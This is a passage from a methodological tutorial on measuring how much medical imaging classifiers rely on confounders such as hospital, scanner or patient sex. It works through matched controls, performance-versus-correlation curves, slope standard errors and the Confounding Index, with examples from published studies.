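Badgeley and colleagues checked their sets by testing each attribute's association with fracture, and found fewer significant associations as they matched on more attributes. But significance is harder to reach in a small set, and testing attributes one at a time misses combinations like the one in the scanner example. A stricter check is to train a simple model to predict disease from all the attributes, without the image. If its AUROC on held-out patients from the matched set is clearly above 0.5, the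 attributes still predict disease. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* includes a similar check of whether sex or recruitment site could still predict binge drinking after each attempt to correct for them.

### A model that kept its score

Badgeley and colleagues repeated the experiment on another model and got a very different result. Gale, Carneiro and colleagues had trained this model on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, as described in *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (2017). On Adelaide test images, its AUROC was 0.99 with randomly chosen controls and 0.99 with controls matched on every available attribute (95% interval 0.98 to 1.0).

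Badgeley and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in data and method. The Adelaide team had more than twice as many training images, about 12% of which showed a fracture. Its labels drew on surgical records as well as radiology reports, and a radiologist reviewed the likely errors. Fracture was also more weakly linked to hospital processes in Adelaide than in New York. A separate network cropped each image to the hip, removing the film edges, which may contain traces of the hospital. The 1,024 × 1,024 pixel crop preserved much more detail.

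The New York model, by contrast, may have had too few fractures in its training data to learn to recognize them. Its design made this harder because the model could only reweight ten numbers that mostly reflected the scanner.

They mention another difference, that the Adelaide patients came from the emergency department. That was true of the test set, but Gale and colleagues also trained on inpatients and outpatients. The model could have learned to use signs of which department a patient came from, and this could not have been detected with a test set from a single department.

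The scanner is a bigger gap in the matching. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) studied the same deep learning model in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* and reported that the Adelaide data did not include the exact scanner models, so the matching presumably left out the attribute that was easiest to read from the New York images.

Their study offers some indirect evidence on this point. In an external validation on 81 images from Stanford University, the model's AUROC was 0.980, but its sensitivity at the cut-off chosen in Adelaide was only 75.0%, compared with 95.5% on Adelaide images. The model still ranked the Stanford images well, though a larger share of the fractures scored below the cut-off. An AUROC calculated within one hospital doesn't detect this kind of shift because it compares only images from that hospital.

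### Are matched controls simply harder?

Badgeley and colleagues conclude that their model predicted fracture indirectly, through the attributes they matched. But matching also replaces typical healthy patients with ones who resemble fracture patients, and these patients' X-rays may be harder to read at any hospital. For example, an 85-year-old who has just fallen may have thin, arthritic bones but no fracture.

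A hypothetical model whose predictions depend only on the bone gives false alarms for 10% of healthy patients with normal bones and 40% of those with worn bones. If 20% of randomly chosen controls have worn bones, the overall false-alarm rate is 16%. If 80% of matched controls have worn bones, the rate is 34%. Matching therefore lowers specificity from 84% to 66%, even though the model's predictions do not depend on the scanner or the department.

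The condition of the bone can affect a fracture detector's accuracy. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that the model was wrong on 2.5% of a sample of 400 Adelaide images, but on three of the six that showed abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease.

The same problem arises with biomarkers, measurements such as the level of a protein in the blood that help to predict a disease. In *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012) used simulations and data on critically ill patients, and found that matching made a marker's own performance look worse than it was, especially when the marker was closely correlated with the matching factors. In some examples, matching reversed the ranking of two markers. An evaluator who compares two imaging models only on a matched set could likewise choose the one that does worse on ordinary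 patients.

Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, conclude that the analysis of a matched study must adjust for the matching attributes. One way is to measure how well the model separates diseased from healthy patients who share those attributes, and average the results. Pooling all the patients before measuring can bias the result.

Order priority is a doubtful attribute to match on, because a doctor who sees a badly twisted leg will mark the order as urgent. The priority then partly reflects the fracture, and matching on it selects patients without fractures who have other alarming injuries. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching on factors that lie between cause and outcome can make a valid marker look weak.

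An unmatched comparison has its own bias. *Methodologic considerations in the design and analysis of nested case-control studies* describes what happens when a matching factor is linked to both the exposure and the disease but the analysis ignores it. Matching then makes the association between exposure and disease look too weak, but choosing controls at random distorts it more, making it look too strong.

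Subsampling can also make a model appear more accurate than it is. Snoek, Miletic and Scholte (2019), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tried to predict gender from brain scans while balancing brain size. The model performed better than expected, and they found through simulations that this was because subsampling tended to discard the cases that were hard to classify.

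The Adelaide result only partly rules out harder controls. It shows that matching does not automatically push a good fracture detector towards chance. But the researchers tested each model only on images from its own hospital system, so nobody knows how the Adelaide model would have done on the matched New York set. The Adelaide matching probably changed the controls less, because it used fewer attributes and they were more weakly linked to fracture. An AUROC of 0.99 also means the scores of broken and healthy hips hardly overlap, so the controls could become noticeably harder before the AUROC changed.

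The New York data offer better evidence. The average age was 67 in the random sample and 75 in the set matched on age and sex, but the AUROC was only 0.01 lower in the matched set. Matching on more variables lowered the AUROC by another 0.24 and barely changed the average age, so older bones alone explain little of the total drop. A model that could detect fractures should still rank some of them above healthy hips, even in difficult cases.

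In one test, however, the model's score added some information to the patient and hospital attributes. The team simulated a doctor who combines the score with the attributes as if they were independent evidence, which gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the attributes alone. The added information may have been a faint sign of the fracture or a trace of an attribute that the team had recorded poorly or not at all. A single model trained on all the information reached 0.91, slightly better than the simulated doctor, who counted the overlapping evidence twice.

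On balance, the New York model could barely detect fractures among similar patients, and most of its original score of 0.78 came from differences between groups of patients. The experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the scanner and how much from visible frailty. Asking radiologists to read the matched images would show whether the controls are harder for people too. Comparing false-alarm rates across scanners, among healthy patients of similar age and symptoms, would help isolate the scanner's effect.

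### Continuous attributes

Gower's method uses patients' actual ages, which keeps age from predicting fracture when φ is 0. The simplest way to handle age is to divide patients at the median and treat the halves as two sites, but this can leave age differences within each half. If the fracture patients in the older half average 82 and the healthy ones 72, age still predicts fracture when φ is 0.

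Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues (2022), in *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models*, developed another solution, confound-isolating cross-validation. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat with a different part each time. Chyzhyk and colleagues instead choose each test set so that the target y (what the model predicts) and the confounder z (the unwanted attribute) are as close to independent as possible. They measure the remaining link by mutual information, the average over the test set of

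log [p(y, z) / (p(y) p(z))]

where p(y, z) is how common a combination is and p(y) p(z) is how common it would be if the two were unrelated. For continuous attributes, they estimate these densities by replacing each person with a small bell curve and adding the curves together.

The algorithm starts with everyone and repeatedly discards four people, who are more likely to be chosen if their ratio inside the logarithm is high. In the toy case of two hospitals with φ = 0.6, the ratio is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6 for diseased patients at site 1 and 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 for healthy ones there, so a diseased patient at site 1 is four times as likely to be discarded as a healthy one. The researchers stopped when a fifth of the people remained, tested on those, and trained on everyone else.

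They tried this on brain scans from people aged 18 to 88, predicting fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, with age as the confounder. The correlation between age and intelligence was −0.67 in the full group of 608 people, −0.17 after the algorithm removed half of them, and close to zero in the final test set.

The average error in predicting intelligence scores rose only from 4.10 points on ordinary test sets to 4.31 on isolated ones. Models trained on shuffled scores, which give the chance level, had errors of 6.05 and 4.60 on the same sets, so the real model's advantage over chance shrank from 1.95 points to 0.29 (p = 0.06). When error is measured in the target's own units, the chance level therefore has to be recalculated for each resampled set. When the same researchers predicted age, with head movement as the confounder, the error on isolated test sets was 6.49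 years, far below the chance level of 15.21.

The method trains a new model for each test set, so it evaluates a training procedure. To test one finished model, an evaluator can apply the selection step to held-out patients without retraining it.

### Combining attributes into one score

Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that estimating mutual information with several confounders takes far more data, and they recommend isolating the most influential one. Another option is to combine the attributes first, using a simple model to estimate each patient's probability of disease, e, from the attributes without the image. The estimate e is a form of propensity score, a standard tool for making groups comparable.

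Giving each healthy image a weight of e/(1 − e) makes the healthy group resemble the diseased one. In the toy case, e is 0.8 at site 1 and 0.2 at site 2, so the weights are 4 and 0.25. The 100 healthy images from site 1 then count as 400, and the 400 from site 2 count as 100, which matches the number of diseased images at each site. As with any reweighting, a few images can dominate the result, in this case healthy images with e close to 1. The method also relies on a good estimate of e.

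Matching and this kind of weighting give only the balanced point. To build an inverted test set, the evaluator can split patients into high and low values of e and treat the two halves as sites 1 and 2 in the four-cell formulas. The result describes dependence on all the attributes together, and some imbalance will remain within each half.

### More than two sites

With three or more hospitals, a single φ no longer describes the link, and Cramér's V has no sign. An evaluator can instead scale each hospital's departure from the average disease rate:

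test rate at a site = average rate + t × (training rate at that site − average rate)

Suppose three hospitals supply equal numbers of images and have training rates of 60%, 30% and 15%, an average of 35%. Then t = 1 reproduces these rates, t = 0 gives 35% at every hospital, and t = −1 gives 10%, 40% and 55%. With two equally large sites and an average rate of one half, t is the test φ divided by the training φ. Merging the smaller hospitals into one "other" site is easier, but it can hide large differences between those hospitals.

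For categories such as hospitals, Chyzhyk and colleagues suggest putting all the data from each site in either the training set or the test set. The model then can't succeed by using differences it learned between the training hospitals, but this tests its performance at a new hospital rather than its reliance on a known one.

### The shrinking sample

Each added attribute makes good matches scarcer. Full matching in New York used only 204 of the 5,763 healthy test images. The interval of 0.46 to 0.58 is probably too narrow, because it does not account for the 411 images coming from just 186 patients. Where good matches are plentiful, the evaluator can use several controls per case.

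In confound-isolating cross-validation, a shortage can cause the same people to appear repeatedly across test sets. Two random test sets, each containing a fifth of the data, should share about 20% of their members. Chyzhyk and colleagues found overlaps of 27% to 36%, which they considered low enough. If the overlap approaches 100%, repeating the procedure adds almost no information.

Some combinations are missing. The fully matched New York set contained all 207 fracture images but only six of the 11 scanners, so at least five scanners had no fracture image in the test data. Matching drops the healthy images from those scanners, so the final AUROC does not measure how the model performs on them.

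## Computing the performance curve and its slope

With two sites, an evaluator can calculate a model's performance at every φ from its results in the four cells, without drawing a new test set for each value. Plotting performance against φ gives the performance curve. Its level is the performance at φ = 0, and its slope is the change in performance per unit of φ. A positive slope means the model does better when the link between site and disease runs the same way as in training.

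### Balanced accuracy

Let TPR1 and TPR2 stand for the model's sensitivity (its true positive rate) at sites 1 and 2, and TNR1 and TNR2 for its specificity (its true negative rate). If half of the images show disease and half come from each site, reweighting gives site 1 a weight of (1 + φ)/2 in sensitivity and (1 − φ)/2 in specificity, equal to its shares of the diseased and healthy images. Balanced accuracy is then a straight line:

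balanced accuracy = level + slope × φ

level = (TPR1 + TPR2 + TNR1 + TNR2)/4

slope = [(TPR1 − TPR2) − (TNR1 − TNR2)]/4

The slope is half the difference between the model's average accuracy in the two cells favoured in training (diseased at site 1, healthy at site 2) and its average accuracy in the other two. In the toy case, the model that uses both kinds of evidence correctly classifies 95% of images in the favoured cells and 60% in the others, so its slope is 0.175. The model that recognises only the hospital has a slope of 0.5, the largest possible, and the model that uses only signs of disease has a slope of 0.

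A slope appears when the model leans towards "diseased" at one site and "healthy" at the other, although sicker patients at site 1 can produce one even if the model uses no shortcut. A difference in image quality between the sites does not necessarily produce a slope. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90% at site 1 and 80% at site 2, the two differences cancel and the line is flat.

The line also depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off is so low that the model classifies every image as diseased, sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0% at both sites, so the slope is 0 even if the scores depend strongly on site.

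With unequal shares the line stays straight, but its slope changes. If p is the share of diseased images, q the share from site 1, and s = √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)], then:

slope = ½ × [(s/p) × (TPR1 − TPR2) − (s/(1 − p)) × (TNR1 − TNR2)]

For the hospital-only model with equal numbers of images from each site, this gives a slope of 0.5 when half of the images show disease and 0.83 when 10% do. Slopes from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same share of diseased images and the same share of images from each site. Setting both shares to one half is a convenient standard because the four cell results are enough to calculate the slope, whatever the make-up of the original test data.

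### AUROC

AUROC compares one diseased image with one healthy image, so its curve depends on where the two come from. Let Aij be the chance that a diseased image from site i outranks a healthy image from site j, with ties counting half. With equal shares, the possible pairs are:

| Diseased image from | Healthy image from | Share of all pairs | Chance of a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| site 1 | site 2 | ((1 + φ)/2)² | A12 |
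| site 2 | site 1 | ((1 − φ)/2)² | A21 |
| site 1 | site 1 | (1 − φ²)/4 | A11 |
| site 2 | site 2 | (1 − φ²)/4 | A22 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the curve:

AUROC(φ) = ((1 + φ)/2)² × A12 + ((1 − φ)/2)² × A21 + ((1 − φ²)/4) × (A11 + A22)

Bender and colleagues obtain the same curve by adding up the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve one cut-off at a time. Working with pairs makes it easier to see what shapes the curve. A model that relies on site does well on the A12 pairs, where site and disease agree, and badly on the A21 pairs, where they conflict. Site does not help on the A11 and A22 pairs, because both images in a pair come from the same hospital. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of bias in clinical labels, calls A11 and A22 within-group AUCs, and A12 and A21 cross-AUCs, or xAUCs, a term it takes from Kallus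 and Zhou.

The AUROC equals A12 at φ = +1, A21 at φ = −1, and the mean of all four values at φ = 0. Grouping the terms by powers of φ gives:

AUROC(φ) = (A11 + A12 + A21 + A22)/4 + φ × (A12 − A21)/2 + φ² × (A12 + A21 − A11 − A22)/4

The φ² term can bend the curve, so the slope may vary with φ. The best single figure for the slope is (A12 − A21)/2. This is the slope at φ = 0 and also the average slope between any φ and −φ, because the φ² term is the same at both points.

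Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, check suspected shortcuts using the gap A12 − A21, which is twice this slope. They decided in advance that a gap above 0.05 would count as reliance on the shortcut. For chest X-rays, the gap for view position (the direction the X-ray was taken from) was 0.225, a slope of about 0.11. For skin lesions, one suspected shortcut was whether doctors had removed the lesion or only followed it up. The part of the model associated with this difference led most decisions for one diagnosis, but the gap was only 0.020.

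The slope alone does not show whether a model can recognise disease. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that ranks cases perfectly within each group but ranks cases from different groups almost entirely by group identity. In a two-site version, every image from site 1 would score above every image from site 2, and diseased images would score above healthy ones within each site. A11, A22 and A12 would all be 1 and A21 would be 0. The slope would be 0.5, the same as for a model that recognises only the site, but the level would be 0.75 instead of 0.5 and the average within-site AUROC would be 1 instead of 0.5. An evaluator should therefore report the level and the within-site AUROC alongside the slope.

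Some studies vary the share of images from each site but keep each site's disease rate fixed. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) did this with breast X-rays from two collections, OPTIMAM and WUSTL. The combined AUROC rose with OPTIMAM's share because OPTIMAM exams tended to get higher scores and included more cancers. At each end of such a curve, all the images come from one collection, so the AUROC is just A11 or A22, and the pairs that reveal reliance on site affect only the middle. Varying φ with fixed shares puts A12 and A21 at the ends, which makes the curve easier to interpret.

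### Worked example: two photoacoustic devices

Bender and colleagues tried to detect peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce blood flow to the limbs, from photoacoustic images of the calf. Their two devices were the same product, but one had broken sensors and the other had sensors that responded too early. Even after they corrected the images for these and other differences, a network could identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0.

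They trained disease models on 96 people with a device–disease correlation of strength 0.5, and others on 96 people with no correlation. They tested both on the same 64 people, 16 per cell. In the correlated training set, 36 of the 48 people scanned on device 2 had the disease, compared with 12 of the 48 scanned on device 1. The published φ for this set is −0.5, because the paper counts φ as positive when disease is more common on device 1. Treating device 2 as site 1 changes it to +0.5 and reverses the sign of every test φ. With the signs reversed, the published results are:

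| φ of the test set | Balanced accuracy, correlated training | AUROC, correlated training | Balanced accuracy, balanced training | AUROC, balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| +0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| −0.5 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| −1 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The paper does not report slopes, but they can be calculated from these figures. For the model trained on correlated data, balanced accuracy falls from 0.81 to 0.41 over two units of φ, a slope of 0.20. The published differences between the devices give the same result. The model's sensitivity is 0.31 higher on device 2 than on device 1 and its specificity is 0.50 lower, so the slope is (0.31 + 0.50)/4, or about 0.20. With 16 people per cell, accuracies of 0.81 and 0.41 correspond to about 26 correct answers out of 32 in the favoured cells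 and 13 out of 32 in the others.

Bender and colleagues describe the bias as a tendency to classify people on device 1 as diseased, but their training counts and their sensitivity and specificity figures show that the tendency applies to people on device 2 instead.

For the same model, A12 is 0.94 and A21 is 0.34, which gives an AUROC slope of 0.30. A healthy person on device 2 gets a higher score than a diseased person on device 1 about two times in three.

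The AUROC of 0.68 at φ = 0 is the mean of all four values, so A11 + A22 must be 4 × 0.68 − 0.94 − 0.34 = 1.44. The average AUROC within a device is therefore about 0.72. With these values, the formula reproduces to within 0.01 the six other AUROCs that Bender and colleagues published for this model.

A model that recognised only the device would score 0.5 within each device. The 0.72 has a standard error (the typical error from the chance selection of people in the test set) of about 0.06 by a common approximation, so the model almost certainly still detects some disease. The model trained on balanced data has a within-device average of about 0.77 or 0.78 by the same calculation, but the test set is too small to show that the difference is real.

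To estimate how strongly each factor affects the scores, we also assume that the scores in every cell follow bell curves of the same width. Under that assumption, the figures imply that disease raises a score by about 0.8 standard deviations and that being scanned on device 2 raises it more, by about 1.4.

The same device effect would change performance less in a model that detected disease better. If disease raised the score by 3 standard deviations, the AUROC slope would be only 0.06, and the slope of balanced accuracy, with a cut-off midway between the diseased and healthy averages, would be 0.10. Slopes therefore measure how much a shortcut affects performance, not how much the scores depend on site.

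The curves for the model trained on balanced data are nearly flat, with slopes of −0.05 for balanced accuracy and about −0.02 for AUROC. However, on an ordinary held-out set with the training correlation, the model trained on correlated data would have had the higher AUROC, 0.82 against 0.76. The two AUROC curves cross near φ = 0.25, so the choice of model depends on the correlation in the test set. The lines for balanced accuracy cross near φ = 0.64, so the balanced model still scores slightly higher on this measure at φ = 0.5.

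### Patient sex in place of the device

The same research group had already studied patient sex in images from one device. In *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025) used data on 147 people and trained models to detect the same disease. They set the ratio of the disease rate in men to the rate in women to 1, 2, 5 and infinity. Half of the people in each set were men and half had the disease, so these ratios correspond to φ = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 if men are treated as site 1.

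Models trained at φ = 1, where all patients with the disease were men and all healthy people were women, had an AUROC 0.21 lower on test sets with φ = 0 than on those with φ = 1. Models trained on balanced data performed consistently across all test sets.

A model that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would have lost 0.5 in AUROC. But sex is much harder to read from these images than the device is, and a network trained to identify sex reached an AUROC of only 0.75 (95% interval 0.52 to 0.94). Used as a disease detector, that network would score 0.75 at φ = 1 and 0.5 at φ = 0, a loss of 0.25. The observed loss of 0.21 is close to what complete reliance on sex would produce, although the wide interval makes this comparison rough.

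Knopp and colleagues used no inverted test sets, so their results cover only half of the curve. They could have calculated the other half from their own data. Their pool of 40 test subjects included diseased women and healthy men, and comparing the scores of these two groups gives A21 directly.

### The standard error of the slope

In a cell with n patients and a true accuracy of p, the measured accuracy has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The cells contain different patients, so their variances add, and the standard error of the slope is:

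standard error = √(sum over the four cells of p(1 − p)/n) / 4

The level of balanced accuracy has the same standard error as the slope, because their terms differ only in sign and squaring removes the signs. The table assumes an accuracy of 75% in every cell. Its last column gives the true slope that a test using a 95% interval would distinguish from zero 80% of the time.

| Patients per cell | Total | Standard error | 95% margin | Slope found 80% of the time |
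|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 0.054 | ±0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.031 | ±0.06 | 0.09 |
| 117 | 468 | 0.020 | ±0.04 | 0.06 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 0.010 | ±0.02 | 0.03 |

Halving the error takes four times as many patients. A test with 16 patients per cell can detect a strong shortcut but will often miss a slope of 0.05. Detecting that slope 80% of the time would take about 147 patients per cell.

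The smallest cell has the largest effect on precision. In the example pool of 2,000 images, the cells hold 400, 600, 50 and 950 patients. The standard error is 0.017, and the 50 diseased patients from site 2 account for 79% of the variance. About 159 patients in each cell, or 636 in total, would give the same precision. Some subgroups in the mammography study also had so few cancers that wide error bars made the effect of the shortcut hard to assess.

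For the photoacoustic models, the published intervals for the differences in sensitivity and specificity imply standard errors of about 0.05 for both slopes. The slope of 0.20 therefore has a 95% interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.31, which is clear evidence of a nonzero slope. The balanced model's interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.05, so the test is too small to rule out a moderate slope, even though the curve looks flat.

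The AUROC slope also has a simple standard error, because A12 and A21 have no patients in common. A12 compares diseased patients from site 1 with healthy ones from site 2, and A21 compares diseased patients from site 2 with healthy ones from site 1. The slope's standard error is half the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors of A12 and A21. For the model trained on correlated data, it is about 0.05, which gives a 95% interval for the slope from 0.20 to 0.40.

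Each of these values comes from 16 diseased and 16 healthy patients, who form 256 diseased-healthy pairs. Treating the pairs as independent observations would make the result look much more precise than it is, because each patient appears in 16 of them. Large public collections allow far greater precision. Huang and colleagues used a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and estimated a gap of 0.225, with a 95% interval of 0.210 to 0.242.

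### Bootstrapping the slope

The bootstrap within cells, also called a stratified bootstrap, gives intervals for the slope, the level and the AUROC curve in one procedure. The interval for the slope is the middle 95% of the resampled slopes. Resampling that ignores the cells would let their sizes vary, and a small cell could end up almost empty. If patients have several images each, the evaluator should resample patients and keep each patient's images together.

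Knopp and colleagues drew 24 people at a time from their pool of 40, with six per cell in the balanced test set. Their intervals describe the uncertainty of a 24-person test, which is probably larger than that of an estimate that uses the whole pool.

The bootstrap is only approximate in small samples. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, measured how often several kinds of interval contain the true value. For classification, they took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs, and treated that distribution as the truth. They then drew thousands of artificial test sets of various sizes and calculated an interval from each.

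In André and colleagues' classification and segmentation tasks, the number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance measure and other factors. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects the resampled values around the original estimate, usually did worse than the percentile method described above. They did not test slopes, but their results suggest caution about intervals based on 16 patients per cell.

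The bootstrap fails when a model gets every patient in a cell right, or every one wrong, because resampling that cell then gives the same result every time. Bender and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 0.50 at φ = 0, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.50, for the model trained with all the disease on one device. But a model that is right on 16 out of 16 patients could easily have a true accuracy of 85%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval for a proportion, one of the methods André and colleagues examined, runs from 79% to 100% in this case. An evaluator who gets a zero-width bootstrap interval should report exact intervals for the four cells instead.

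### Why a good line fit proves little

In a resampled stress test, the formula for balanced accuracy puts the plot of performance against φ on a straight line, however small the cells are. A common way to estimate the slope is to fit a line to performance at several values of φ and report how well it fits, but here a good fit is almost no evidence that the estimated slope is reliable.

The values in the worked example fall by exactly 0.05 for each 0.25 step in φ. A regression through the nine published points therefore fits perfectly and gives a standard error of zero for the slope, but the real standard error is about 0.05. Adding more values of φ makes the plot smoother but does not make the slope estimate more precise, because it adds no patients.

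The same problem arises, less visibly, when an evaluator draws a separate subsample for each φ. The points then scatter a little, but they still reuse many of the same patients. If the few diseased patients from site 2 are unusually hard to diagnose, they lower every point where they carry much weight, and the fitted line becomes steeper without fitting worse. The stratified bootstrap avoids this problem.

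The line fit can still reveal mistakes. If the balanced accuracy curve bends more than sampling noise would explain, the evaluator may have let the shares change between test sets or chosen a new cut-off for each one. This check does not work for AUROC, whose curve can bend even when the evaluator has made no mistake.

### Comparing two models

When two models are tested on the same patients, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their slopes within each bootstrap sample and compute the confidence interval from those differences. Patients who are hard to diagnose affect both models, so much of the error they share cancels in the difference.

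The gain can be large. Suppose there are 16 patients per cell and each model is right on 75% of them. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, exactly one model is right on 37.5% of patients, and the standard error of the difference in slope is 0.077. If they make mostly the same mistakes, and exactly one is right on only 10% of patients, the standard error is 0.040. Movahhedrad and colleagues apply the same principle to AUROC by subtracting one score's result from the other's for each pair of cases before averaging.

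In the worked example, the models' slopes of balanced accuracy differ by about 0.25. The paper does not give a paired interval, but treating the errors as unrelated gives a range of roughly 0.11 to 0.40, which excludes zero, so the models differ clearly even without pairing.

A test on paired scores can still be invalid. *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model* (2024) scored its two best models on the same 100 bootstrap samples of its test images. It then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a standard test for paired measurements, to the 100 pairs of AUROCs. This treats each bootstrap sample as new data, although all 100 come from the same images.

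Suppose one model's AUROC is 0.01 higher than another's, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. The 95% interval for the difference is −0.01 to 0.03, so the models may well be equally good. But the difference will be positive in about 84 of 100 bootstrap samples, and a Wilcoxon test on those 100 differences will typically give a p-value below one in a billion. Drawing more bootstrap samples makes the p-value smaller, even though the number of patients stays the same.

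An evaluator should also compare the models across the whole range of φ, since their ranking may change. Movahhedrad and colleagues examined 595 pairs of methods for estimating a language model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method had the higher AUROC on each task separately but the lower AUROC on some mixture of the tasks. A model with a higher AUROC at each hospital may therefore not have a higher AUROC on the hospitals' pooled images.

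### Variation between training runs

All these intervals measure the uncertainty in one trained model's results due to the choice of test patients. André and colleagues distinguish this from the variation between models trained by the same procedure, which also depends on the training data and random starting values. A hospital deciding whether to use a particular model needs an interval of the kind described here. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces reliance on site has to train several models with it and report how their slopes vary.

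For the photoacoustic results, Bender and colleagues trained five models at each training correlation, each on a different random draw of people, and averaged their scores. The published curve describes this combined model, and any one of the five might have a steeper or flatter curve. The bootstrap resampled only the test patients, so the intervals do not show how much the result would change if the researchers trained another five models.

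Bender and colleagues' supplement also has tables for a second type of network. The AUROCs, balanced accuracies and intervals in these tables are identical to the first network's, probably because of a printing error. Bender and colleagues report that the second network showed the same pattern, but the tables cannot confirm it.

Knopp and colleagues repeated part of their experiment ten times, training a new set of models each time. They measured how much more often the models missed disease in women than in men, relative to false alarms. When the ratio of disease rates in training rose from 5 to infinity, the measure's median across the ten runs increased, but its mean fell slightly. They attribute the inconsistency to the small test pool. All ten runs used the same 40 people, so more runs would not have removed the effect of any peculiarities in that group.

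If R training runs share the same test patients, the variance of their average slope is approximately the variance due to the patients plus the variance between runs divided by R. Suppose the standard error due to the patients is 0.054, as it is with 16 patients per cell, and the slopes of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.04. The total standard error is then 0.067 with one run and 0.057 with five, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.054. With 117 patients per cell, increasing the runs from one to five would reduce it from 0.045 to 0.027.

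## Varying the correlation in the training data instead

A resampled stress test measures how much one trained model relies on site. Researchers can instead vary the correlation between site and disease in the training data to measure how easily a training method produces models that rely on site. They train a new model at each of several correlations, give every model the same test, and look at how performance changes as the training correlation grows.

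The training sets come from one pool, and the four-cell formulas give their make-up. Their total size, share of diseased images and share from each site must stay the same. Otherwise, a model trained at a high φ might do worse only because it had fewer training images. The test set is either balanced or made up of the cells that go against the training correlation.

A hospital considering a finished product needs the stress test, because it usually can't retrain the product and its patients aren't affected by what a different training set would have produced. Varying the correlation in the training data suits a developer who has no finished model yet and is choosing a training method or deciding which patient attributes to balance during recruitment. It is also useful for choosing an encoder, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers for a simpler classifier. An encoder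 is frozen if its weights stay fixed while the classifier learns.

The two designs can lead to opposite conclusions. A method that easily picks up shortcuts may still produce a harmless model if φ was close to zero in the training data, while a more resistant method may produce a model that depends heavily on site if φ was 0.95.

Retraining also takes a lot of data. At φ = 1, the entire training set comes from two cells, so each must have enough images for half of it. If the researcher wants to test both directions of the correlation and the smallest cell has 50 images, no training set can exceed 100. Bender and colleagues used 96 people per training set, fewer than half of those they had not reserved for testing. Results from such small sets may not apply to a model trained on many thousands of images.

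### The Confounding Index

Ferrari, Retico and Bacciu (2019), in *Measuring the effects of confounders in medical supervised classification problems*, turned this design into a single number between 0 and 1. Their Confounding Index measures how easily an attribute misleads a given classifier on a given task. The calculation has six steps:

1. Train a model on a balanced set with N people in each of the four cells.
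2. Choose a bias b between 0 and 1. Train another model on N(1 + b) people in each of the two favoured cells (diseased at site 1, healthy at site 2) and N(1 − b) in each of the other two. The total is always 4N.
3. On people who were not in the training set, measure A12, the AUROC for diseased people from site 1 against healthy people from site 2, and A21, the AUROC for the opposite pair. Repeat with several random draws and average the results.
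4. Do this for a series of values of b up to 1, and calculate the area between the two curves.
5. Check that A12 rises and A21 falls as b grows, ignoring fluctuations small enough to be noise.
6. Repeat everything with the two sites swapped, so that disease is commoner at site 2, and take the larger of the two areas.

The area for one direction is the integral from 0 to 1 of [A12(b) − A21(b)] db. If only one direction passes the check in step 5, its area is the index. If neither passes, the index is undefined, and Ferrari and colleagues suspect that the researcher did not match the groups on some other attribute.

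With these cell counts, b is equal to the φ of the training set. The AUROC slope of a single model is (A12 − A21)/2, so the index is twice the average slope of all the models trained between φ = 0 and φ = 1. The index approaches 1 only if even a very small bias in the training data completely misleads the classifier.

The procedure records a single AUROC at b = 0 and uses it as the starting point of both curves. This assumes that a model trained on balanced data ranks both pairs equally well, which may be false if, for example, the diseased patients at one site are sicker. Measuring A12 and A21 separately at b = 0 would reveal any difference.

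Swapping the sites matters when site and disease affect the same parts of the image. Suppose a disease and one scanner both brighten the same region. The two effects add up and make the shortcut strong if that scanner is used for most of the diseased patients, but partly cancel if it is used for most of the healthy ones. In simulations, Ferrari and colleagues found that the two areas were equal when site and disease affected separate features, but could differ greatly, and even have opposite signs, when site and disease affected some of the same features.

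The simulations also showed that the same site effect does less harm when the disease is easier to detect. An index therefore applies to a specific combination of attribute, task and classifier, and must be recalculated for each new task.

Ferrari and colleagues designed the index partly as an alternative to a 2018 method by Neto and colleagues that needs only one data set. That method shuffles the disease labels within each site and retrains the model. Any remaining performance is meant to reflect site alone, but shuffling only partly breaks the link between image and disease. In the toy case of two hospitals with φ = 0.6, 68% of the images keep their correct label after the shuffle, so a model can still learn the disease from them. In a simulation where the attribute had no effect on the data, Ferrari and colleagues found that the method's estimate of confounding still rose with the bias.

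### What the index showed for brain scans

Ferrari and colleagues applied the index to ABIDE, a public collection of brain MRI scans from 2,226 people at 40 sites. They trained a logistic regression classifier to tell people with autism from people without it, using 296 measurements of each brain, such as the volume and thickness of its parts.

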